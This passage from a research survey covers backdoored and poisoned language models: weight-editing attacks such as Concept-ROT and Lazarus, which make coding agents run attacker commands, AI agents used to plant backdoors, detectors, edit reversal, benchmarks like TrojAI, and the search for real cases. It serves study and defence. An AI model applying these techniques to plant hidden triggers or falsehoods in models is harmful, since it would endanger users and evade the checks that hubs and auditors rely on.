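The backdoor also persisted after fine-tuning on the full training sets, with an ASR of 91.6% to 94.0% for sentiment and 94.7% to 98.2% for news. This was a mild test, because the fine-tuning method, QLoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In the final version of the paper, Qiu and colleagues argue that earlier work on yes-or-no tasks had led users to underestimate the risk from backdoored language models.

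### Topics as triggers

In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) used editing to make a whole topic the trigger. They tested eight topics, including chemistry, ancient civilizations and pop culture. In the first experiments, the edited model answered any question on the chosen topic with only "No." The attacker could adjust how closely a question had to match the topic. In a later experiment, the model answered most harmful questions about computer science but still refused those about other subjects.

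Some of the edits by Grimes and colleagues needed only five examples, or about 100 tokens of text. They contrast this with the roughly 100 million tokens used for *Sleeper Agents*, but the comparison is loose because the two projects planted different behaviours. In their abstract, they call topic triggers an entirely new class of attack. In 2023, Yan and colleagues had already made a model respond to a topic by poisoning its training data, so the new part was doing it with an edit.

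Early edits meant to suppress a model's refusals often failed because the model began to comply and then refused. Later papers, such as *DualEdit* (2025), report reducing this problem.

### Edits that need no trigger

An attacker spreading a falsehood may want every user to see it, as with PoisonGPT. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing could plant such falsehoods in five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared everyday falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, with technical ones about subjects like cell biology.

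When Chen and colleagues edited Llama 3 with ROME, the model gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions about everyday falsehoods and 70% of reworded ones. On Alpaca, the same method worked on only 45% of direct questions. The researchers conclude that technical falsehoods are harder to implant, but the size of the difference depends on how the question is asked. Averaged over the five models, ROME edits worked on 74% of direct questions about everyday falsehoods and 65% of those about technical ones. When the question used another name for the same subject, the figures were 50% and 16%.

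Their most successful method overall was in-context editing, which puts the false statement in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. An attacker cannot use it to hide anything in a model uploaded to a hub, so the ROME results are more relevant to that threat.

Chen and colleagues also used ROME to implant stereotypes in Llama 3, which raised its share of biased answers from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. Judging by the spacing of the reported percentages, each category probably had only about 25 test cases. Chen and colleagues also report that implanting one biased sentence about women made models more biased on unrelated questions, including some about race.

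### Lazarus and agents that run commands

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published Lazarus, an attack that makes an agent issue a command the attacker chose. The attacker might be someone who publishes an altered model or an employee who can change a company's weights before deployment. The trigger can be an ordinary string in the user's request or in text the agent reads while it works. One short command can fetch a much larger program, as with the agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored through pretraining data, so the possible damage depends mostly on the agent's permissions.

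| Model | Neurons edited | Examples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal, 8 billion parameters | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal, 8 billion parameters | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The smaller model has over 12,000 neurons in the layer that the attack edits. The table does not support the abstract's claim that the larger models are "equally vulnerable". With 23 examples, the attack worked on Qwen3.6 only about half the time, and with a hundred times more data its success rate was still well below that on the smaller model. For Nemotron-Terminal, more data mainly reduced the edit's effect on ordinary predictions.

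These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model would predict the attacker's command at the right point. In most of these tests, the command just printed a short, harmless message. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that further tests are needed in which triggered agents act freely. They also tried a single edit of Qwen3.6 on three agent programs that require commands in different formats. The edited model produced the complete command 74.8% and 26.2% of the time in the two formats the edit had been fitted to, and 40% of the time in the third.

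The model never predicted the command in 2,169 recorded sessions without the trigger. This is strong evidence that the false trigger rate is low, though it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%.

Zeng and colleagues describe the backdoor as invisible to benchmarks. Qwen3.6's score on one set of competition mathematics problems fell from 61.7% to 57.5% or 60.4%, depending on the trigger, and its score on a second set hardly changed. On a set of 88 command-line tasks, the clean model completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could be chance, but the test is too small to rule out a modest loss of ability.

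Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, found the central idea in February 2026 while running the model Opus 4.5. Zeng and colleagues told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere, then spent several months testing the attack and developing defences before publishing it.

### Language models as editors

In weight-space programming, a language model reads another network's weights and changes them directly to meet a goal stated in plain language. Its first users wanted to repair or improve models. Three papers from November 2026 examined whether it could also plant backdoors.

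Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five language models the weights of trained networks and a description of the backdoor they wanted. The editors could not see any task data, run the network or compute gradients. The table gives the ASR for the edited networks, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Editor | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
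| No edit | 0.6% (95.0%) | 1.3% (92.0%) | 0.9% (94.8%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (95.0%) | 100% (90.5%) | 100% (94.5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% (95.0%) | 100% (83.5%) | 0.9% (94.5%) |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% (95.0%) | 100% (85.8%) | 0.9% (80.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% (95.0%) | 100% (69.5%) | 3.5% (75.5%) |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% (95.0%) | 1.3% (91.6%) | 1.0% (94.8%) |

All five editors backdoored the digit classifier, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets. The digit test used a white patch in the bottom right corner, much like the one in *BadNets* (2017). Such a patch is easy for an editor to isolate. Astra changed six of the network's roughly 235,000 parameters.

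The news classifier was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the trigger was one ordinary word at the end of the article. Astra changed 0.02% of the model's weights. On the photographs, DeepSeek changed the fewest weights of the four successful editors but did the most damage. Its edited network mistook 24% of ordinary photographs of other things for aeroplanes, the target class.

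Wang and colleagues evaluated the edited models they had, but they lacked a complete record of attempts. Their results show what each editor produced, not how often it would succeed or refuse if asked again.

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a version of the same DeepSeek model. They used a low reasoning setting, but gave the model labelled reviews and let it test its edits on the target. In 18 runs on three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, the average ASR was 99.2% on the kind of review used for editing and 97.6% on another kind. A run took about 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average. The edited models' general ability scores stayed within 1.7 points of the originals'. Feedback from the target probably explains much of the improvement, though the two studies also used different targets and triggers.

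Liu and colleagues took more care to avoid false triggers than most earlier researchers. The trigger was a single symbol in a fixed place after the review, and the edited model had to ignore four near misses, such as the same symbol doubled or placed inside the review. First attempts often failed, raising the error rate on near misses by 25 to 55 percentage points. Further editing reduced the increase to an average of about 3.7 points on the original kind of review. In one run, the increase was still 11 points on that kind and 17 on the other.

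In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which generate text from an image and a text prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 made the edits. In three models that screen images for unsafe content, the backdoor caused harmful images to be classified as safe, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 93% to 100%. In two models that read text from documents, it produced a fixed string with an ASR of 78% to 100%. Performance on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1.

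The trigger changed each pixel by at most four brightness levels out of 256. Dabholkar and colleagues call this imperceptible based on a standard measure of pixel differences, which is weaker evidence than the test with human viewers in *WaNet*. The trigger worked poorly on tall, narrow images. For one of the document models, the ASR was 100% on receipts of ordinary shape but 55% on those two to three times as tall as they were wide. When the attack failed, the model's answers were still wrong, because they contained a garbled version of the attacker's string.

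Each completed run cost between about $10 and $29. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six runs on the image-screening models and none of the others. The abstract states that an attacker can plant a backdoor simply by "asking an agent to do it". This understates the researchers' work, because they had built a working environment with special tools, sample images, a scoring server and a written method for the agent to follow.

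The agents in *TrojanMaxxing* took between one and two and a half hours, whereas BadEdit, an earlier method, took two minutes on GPT-2 XL. The main advantage of using agents is that the user needs less expertise, since they no longer have to choose which layer to edit or work out the update.

### Comparing a model with a trusted original

All these attacks change weights, so a defender who has a trustworthy copy of the original model can look for the change. If the uploader says the model is an exact copy, the defender only needs to compare its hash with the original publisher's.

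If the uploader says that they have fine-tuned the model, the hashes will differ anyway, and the defender has to examine the weights. One simple measure is the relative change in each neuron. With $w_n$ for a neuron's original weights and $w'_n$ for its new ones, it is:

$$d_n=\frac{\lVert w'_n-w_n\rVert}{\lVert w_n\rVert}$$

Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the original because fine-tuning makes small changes in many places, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes in a few. For example, if fine-tuning changed nearly all of a layer's 12,000 neurons by about 1% but seven neurons changed by 200%, those seven would stand out even though they are only 0.06% of the layer.

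Comparing a model's weights with the original's can reveal changes that behavioural tests miss. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered about 0.0002% of the entries in Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, so that a trigger would produce a short marker. On eight fixed prompts, the altered model's most likely next token always matched the original's, but comparing the two models' weights revealed a large outlier.

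Liu and colleagues point out that overall accuracy can also fail to reveal an edit that adds errors in one class and removes as many from another. For example, if an edit makes a model misclassify 50 more positive reviews and 50 fewer negative ones, its overall accuracy stays the same. Checking each class separately would reveal the shift.

A defender who wants to compare a model with its original may not have the original, or the uploader may name the wrong one. Comparison is also much less useful against backdoors planted by training. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their news classifier on clean data, over 99.99% of its parameters changed, and further training on poisoned data changed 99.84%, so a defender could not tell those two models apart by counting altered weights. As with poisoned pretraining data, the original may also contain the backdoor if an insider altered the weights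 before release.

A difference in the weights also reveals little about the editor's intentions. Chen and colleagues found that tests of general knowledge and reasoning did not reliably distinguish malicious edits from ordinary corrections, so someone still has to find out what the edit does.

### Detection without an original

Grimes and colleagues thought that existing methods for analysing trained backdoors might not work on edited ones, and that searching for the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, would probably fail if the trigger was a topic. By November 2026 several groups had tested detectors designed for edited weights.

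Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 models edited with Lazarus and 103 unedited public models. Their detector looks for unusual neurons in the last feed-forward layer and combines five measurements into a probability that the model is edited. They developed two of the measurements by studying how language models inspected the weights, and based the other three on how the attack works. They fitted the detector on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 unedited ones (9.7%).

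The test included so few clean models that the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. All 114 edited models also came from only three base models and one family of attack. The researchers acknowledge that other kinds of edit might give different results.

Even a false-positive rate of 9.7% would be a problem on a large hub. Suppose one in 1,000 models has a backdoor of this kind. Among 100,000 models, the detector would find about 91 of the 100 backdoored ones but also flag about 9,700 clean ones. Fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct. The detector could still help choose which models to examine more closely.

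A language model can also inspect the weights directly. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with up to two hours for each, and let them answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The table also includes Tanveer's scanner, Neural Sentinel, which combines several tests of a model's weights and outputs.

| Method | Edited models identified | Clean models called edited | Other results |
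|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | Undecided on the other 102 clean models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | Called 47 edited models clean |
| Neural Sentinel | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 | Called all 17 clean models suspicious |

Astra rarely flagged a clean model as edited, but it never confidently classified one as clean. Opus classified 96 of the 103 clean models as clean, but it also classified 41% of the edited ones that way, so a clean result from Opus would give a user only limited reassurance.

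Neural Sentinel also failed to clear any of the clean models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Every "backdoored" verdict was therefore correct in this small test, but a "suspicious" verdict gave the user almost no information. Tanveer presents the scanner as an aid to investigation and does not claim that it can approve models for use. The 22 models were also a development set, so its results on new ones could be worse.

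In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to each model's weights, without letting it run the model or see the original. The agent flagged every edited model and classified every clean one as unedited. However, the completed attacks had produced only seven edited models, and the edits often connected several parts of a model, from the image input to the words of the answer. That may have left more clues than Lazarus edits, which are confined to a few neurons in one layer. The larger test is a better guide to what an auditor would miss.

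### Undoing an edit

A defender who suspects an edit may be able to reverse it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* reports a method that uses only the altered weights to recover the new answer an editor inserted, with up to 99% accuracy. This could help an investigator distinguish a correction from a falsehood. The paper also reports a method that reversed up to 94% of edits without any information about the edited fact.

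In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on largely the same small set of weights, whichever fact they change. A single mask over those weights reversed 80% of the edits used to develop it and over 70% of new ones. Applying the mask during editing lowered the edits' success rate from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it.

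The old fact may even be recoverable without changing the weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, learned a reusable addition to the input that steers an edited model towards its earlier answers. Across three language models and five editing methods, it recovered 80% of facts not used to develop it. An auditor could use this to check whether a model once gave a different answer. These three methods are for edited facts, though, and may not work on a backdoor that adds a command, because there is no earlier fact to recover.

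A cruder approach is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and may disrupt a delicate edit. Dabholkar and colleagues tested it on their edited models and concluded that it either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. One image-screening model kept an ASR of 100% at both precisions they tried. Several others lost the backdoor but failed on clean images, although unedited models still worked after quantization. However, one result contradicts their conclusion. At the lower precision, another screening model lost its backdoor and still agreed with its unedited version on 98% of clean inputs. Quantization can therefore remove a backdoor without ruining the model, but a user who doesn't know about the backdoor cannot tell whether it has been removed.

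### What model hubs could do

In their position paper *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that people can upload and download altered models without verification. They call for research on models that resist tampering and for better safeguards where people share models.

Zeng and colleagues want hubs and vendors to have AI agents scan the weights of every model they host, and to compare each model with the original it is said to come from. Before anyone downloads a model, the hub should show where it came from and whether it has passed an audit, and warn that passing does not guarantee safety. Zeng and colleagues also recommend that companies test their agent platforms with deliberately backdoored models, and that users not treat a high download count as evidence that a model is safe.

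They also recommend that publishers sign a record of each model's origin and later changes. A valid signature shows who released the model and that nobody has altered it since, but, like a hash, it does not protect against a dishonest publisher.

Zeng and colleagues agree with Hu and colleagues that agents should need a user's approval before running risky commands, although the user still has to recognize a bad one. Zeng and colleagues also advise users to keep passwords and important files where the agent can't access them and to log what it does.

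## Benchmarks, competitions and cases outside the laboratory

BadEdit had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on reviews, while Lazarus, with 23 examples, had 51% on Qwen3.6. These rates don't show which attack is stronger, because the models and tasks differed. BadEdit had to make a small model from 2019 give one expected word, whereas Lazarus had to make a recent model with 27 billion parameters predict a whole command at the right point in a session. Papers also differ in how much data they poison, which triggers they use and which inputs they count. Several groups have therefore run many attacks under the same conditions to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the test.

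### Image attacks on equal terms

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced four attacks on image classifiers in roughly their original settings, then changed one setting at a time. Two were backdoor attacks, the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger attack by Saha and colleagues. The other two were targeted poisoning attacks, which use no trigger and make the network misclassify one particular image. They averaged each result over 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes, whereas some earlier papers had relied on one trained network or one target image.

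Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger attack worked 69% of the time in its baseline setting, which used a variant of AlexNet, a network design from 2012. On ResNet-18, which a real victim would be more likely to use, its success rate was as low as 18%. The success rates of the two targeted attacks fell from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19% when the victim randomly flipped and cropped the training images, which is standard practice.

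Some "clean-label" images were visibly altered, and one targeted attack changed a picture of a cat so much that it was unrecognizable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited every pixel change to 8 brightness levels out of 255, all the attacks became less effective. The limit also matters for comparisons, because the paper on one attack had compared it with a rival that followed a different rule about pixel changes.

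They also argue that the poisoning rate is a poor basis for comparing attacks, because an attack's success at a given rate can depend strongly on the size of the dataset, which varies from paper to paper. Souly and colleagues later found a similar problem with percentages in language-model pretraining. The benchmark proposed in the earlier paper fixes the limit on pixel changes and uses modern networks. It has separate tests for networks trained from scratch and for pre-trained ones, and it divides the pre-trained tests by whether the attacker knows the victim's network.

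*BackdoorBench* (2024) implements 20 attacks and 32 defences in one codebase and reports 11,492 evaluations of an attack against a defence. That averages about 18 evaluations for each of the 640 possible pairs, so readers can check whether a defence works widely or only in the setting its inventors chose. A fixed collection of attacks still favours new defences, because it cannot include attacks designed to get around them. The first paper on fine-pruning had already shown that an attacker who expects pruning can defeat it.

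### Language models under the same test

Cui and colleagues evaluated backdoor attacks on text classifiers under a common framework and grouped them by threat model. They found that rewriting sentences changed the meaning more than inserting words did, which weakened the claim that rewriting is stealthier.

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for models that write free text. Their benchmark, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, includes over 200 experiments with eight attacks. They tested five data poisoning attacks on four chat models, using the same training settings and trying to produce four target behaviours.

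Even under these conditions, results varied so widely by attack, task and model size that a single success rate would mean very little. One attack, called Sleeper, uses a year as its trigger. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it made the model misclassify sentiment 98.8% of the time and refuse harmless requests 54.9% of the time, but it slanted the model's opinions only 5.1% of the time. Another attack, based on Yan and colleagues' topic triggers, slanted opinions 13.8% of the time on the same model and 81.7% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter version.

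Li and colleagues also tested the original models with the triggers, which shows how much of each success rate comes from the backdoor. These are the rates at which the models answered harmful requests, rounded to whole numbers:

| Model | Original model with trigger | Average of five backdoored models with trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 26% | 84% | 58 points |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 16% | 90% | 74 points |
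| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32% | 84% | 53 points |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 83% | 89% | 6 points |

Mistral's 89% is similar to the other results, but the original model already answered most of these requests. In the sentiment tests, the original models also "succeeded" 51% to 57% of the time, probably because the count included reviews that already belonged to the target class. The spacing of the percentages suggests that the figures for the original Llama 2 models may rest on as few as 19 requests.

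The benchmark does not test every attack under the same conditions. For BadEdit and two others, the researchers used the inventors' code and settings to get the best results, so the benchmark cannot show whether editing works better than poisoning. Because of an arithmetic error, the paper gives the average refusal rate for the smaller Llama 2 as 92.09%, but its five figures average 84.09%. The seven defences in the benchmark were largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests.

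### How "BadNet" became a text attack

*BackdoorLLM* lists an attack called "BadNet", which uses a single word as its trigger. The paper cites Gu and colleagues for it, but their BadNets experiments used images of handwritten digits and road signs. Papers on text often use the name for a simple baseline, in which the attacker inserts a fixed word into some training examples, changes their labels and trains the model as usual. This is the original method with a word in place of the image patch, so the name makes some sense as shorthand.

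The shorthand has since turned into a historical error. Zhou and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that BadNet introduced the concept of backdoor attacks and used rare tokens as triggers. They cite the 2017 image paper, which contains no text experiments. Meaningless strings of letters became well known as triggers through later work on language models, such as Kurita and colleagues' 2020 paper.

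The mistake can mislead readers about results as well as credit. A "BadNet" success rate in a paper on language models measures how well a fixed word works as a trigger in that paper's setup, so it is not evidence about Gu and colleagues' attack. Similarly, the 5.1% reported for "Sleeper" in *BackdoorLLM* does not mean that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were weak, because Hubinger and colleagues trained different models to do different things.

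### TrojAI

Benchmarks with public models let researchers adjust a detector until it works on those models. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tried to prevent this in TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020. In each round, NIST released models labelled as clean or backdoored for practice. Teams then submitted detection programs, which NIST ran without network access on hidden models. Outside researchers could also submit programs to a public leaderboard.

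*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models in 27 datasets. About half of the models had backdoors. The models' tasks ranged from recognizing images to detecting malware. Only 194 were in the datasets for large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

The teams settled on two main approaches. Some looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was fast and worked best on small models when similar models were available for comparison. Others tried to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. This took much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

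Even very simple methods could compete in some rounds. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies a logistic regression classifier to the models' weights and tests it on six TrojAI rounds and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. But the organisers supplied labelled example models made in much the same way as the test models, which someone who downloads a single suspicious model would not have. In the later TrojAI rounds, many models also started from the same pre-trained weights and changed little, which made detection easier for methods that examine weights.

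Reese and colleagues acknowledge that detectors easily overfitted to a particular round. Many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the models. Combining detectors from different teams improved results on the test models but was less reliable on another set that NIST had held back.

The detectors were also scored on unusually strong backdoors. In the language-model round of April 2024, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The main measure was AUC, which is 0.5 for a detector that cannot separate clean from backdoored models and 1.0 for one that separates them perfectly. Four teams scored 1.0 on the round's 12 test models. When the testers tried the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the worst detector did about as well as random guessing.

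Weaker backdoors were not always harder to find. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of test lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. Still, the language-model result is a concern because some attackers do not need a reliable trigger. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, for example, an attacker needed only one success in many attempts.

In a separate experiment, the programme's testers trained linear probes, which Anthropic had proposed for finding sleeper agents, on internal activations from 40 backdoored language models. The average best AUC was 0.935. It was 0.998 for models that had learned to produce the target text right after the trigger, and 0.865 for models in which the text could appear anywhere later. The testers used the known triggers to train the probes, so the results are better evidence of where a backdoor is active than of how to find an unknown one.

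Many false alarms came from "natural trojans", bad shortcuts that a clean model can learn, such as linking cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. The difference may not matter to a user, since both weaknesses need fixing, but natural trojans make it harder to accuse the model's supplier of tampering.

The report's summary overstates its results when it calls traditional detection methods "obsolete" for large language models. Four detectors had just achieved perfect scores on language models, though only against triggers that were fixed phrases and worked reliably. The programme did little testing with abstract or conversational triggers, so its experiments do not show how badly detectors would do against them. The results better support the summary's claim that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. The repair methods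 weakened backdoors, but none could guarantee that a model was clean.

### A contest to recover planted triggers

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge moved from classifiers to language models. According to *Competition Report*, entrants looked for specific prompts that would produce given outputs. In the 2024 contest, held alongside the SaTML conference on machine learning security, entrants instead looked for a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request.

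The organisers, who included Rando and Tramèr, planted a different trigger in each of five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They poisoned 25% of the human feedback, five times the rate Rando and Tramèr had needed, to make sure the backdoors were strong. Entrants received the models and a reward model that scored how safe an answer was. For each Llama 2 model, they submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens, which the organisers added to 2,300 private test questions.

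An entry's score was the sum of the average safety scores for the five models, so a lower score meant more harmful answers. The last column shows how much of the gap between no trigger and the planted triggers each entry closed:

| Entry | Score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 12.0 | 0% |
| Cod, third place | −20.4 | 65% |
| Krystof Mitka, second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| TML, first place | −33.4 | 91% |
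| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

Five of the 12 entries scored above zero. Mitka found one of the planted triggers exactly and another except for its last character. On one model, TML found a string that made the answers more harmful than the planted trigger did. The string shared no tokens with that trigger, so a search can expose a dangerous weakness without revealing what the attacker planted.

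The best results depended on help that a real defender would probably not have. The top two entries compared the five models with each other, which worked because they all came from the same base model and had different triggers. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Entrants also knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, whereas a user would first have to find out whether there was one.

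### Malicious code is a different problem

Reports of "poisoned" AI software can refer either to ordinary malicious code in a package or model file, which runs when somebody installs or loads it, or to a backdoor in the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction.

There are confirmed attacks of the first kind. In November 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent software had appeared on PyPI, a public site for Python packages. The releases stole login credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and other services as soon as Python started. The attack targeted AI developers but did not involve a model's weights. Reese and colleagues also describe files on a model hub that ran malicious code and had no hidden trigger.

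Two other cases come closer to poisoning, though neither is a documented backdoor with a trigger. Attackers have tried to gradually shift Gmail's spam filter so that it would accept more of their messages. A ByteDance intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code, but little information about the case is public.

### Demonstrations by researchers

A company put PoisonGPT's altered weights on a public hub, but only as a demonstration. The 2026 demonstrations also came from researchers, who focused on models that write code or run commands.

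In July 2026, the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open model in about an hour for less than $100. Antipov (2026) says in the Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that ten training examples were enough to make the model regularly write code with a serious security flaw. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter.

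Antipov does not describe a trigger, and without one the attack would be poisoning rather than a backdoor in the strict sense. A French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, does mention hidden behaviours that appear only under specific conditions. Neither gives a success rate to compare with those of published attacks. The low price is plausible, since MEGen and BadEdit had already needed only minutes and a few examples, but it covers only altering the model. A real attacker would also have to persuade people to use it.

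David Kaplan, who heads AI security at the company Origin, had earlier built a model that secretly e-mailed data to an outsider when it worked on drug development. The trigger was the subject of the task, as in *Concept-ROT*.

In November 2026, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which explains how poisoned datasets or model files can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which gives detailed results from tests of two open models in three coding-agent programs. The target behaviours could steal data, alter it or make a system unusable, and the highest attack success rate was 96.2%.

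In this threat model, the attacker publishes a model with poisoned weights and has no control over who uses it or how. The trigger can be anywhere in the text the agent reads. Some backdoored models did better than the clean ones on standard tests, which would give people a reason to choose them. But Syros and colleagues found coding agents harder to backdoor than chat models, because ordinary poisoned training made the agents worse at programming and the researchers had to repair the damage with further training. They also point out that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded model has no backdoor.

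### Looking for real cases

Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations from 2020, well before these demonstrations, in which companies feared data poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. These fears are weak evidence of how often attacks happen, and 28 organisations are too few to represent industry as a whole.

There is still no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or a state planting a triggered backdoor in released weights. The TrojAI teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild", but warned against taking this as a guarantee of safety. In November, Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft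 had not seen anyone use the Lazarus technique outside research. Carlini and colleagues had found no sign of attackers buying expired domains to poison image datasets.

These searches could easily have missed something. Suppose investigators scan 1,000 randomly chosen models with a detector that finds 30% of backdoors, and they find none. If 1% of all models had a backdoor, the chance of this happening would be

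$$(1-0.01\times 0.3)^{1000}\approx 5\%$$

so the scan could not confidently rule out a rate just below 1%. On a hub with a million models, that would still mean almost 10,000 backdoored ones. The TrojAI results give good reason to expect missed backdoors, particularly in large models and when the trigger works only some of the time.

Victims might not recognize an attack either. If a coding agent runs a harmful command, its owner may blame an ordinary mistake or a malicious instruction on a web page. A company that finds a backdoor may keep quiet about it. A backdoor that nobody has triggered yet would have no victims to report it.

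Another, simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that attackers have had little need for backdoors. The PyPI attackers could steal credentials with ordinary code, without waiting for a model to encounter a trigger. Ordinary code may lose some of this advantage as companies give downloaded models access to more of their systems, because software scanners look for malicious code and cannot detect what a model's weights will make it do.
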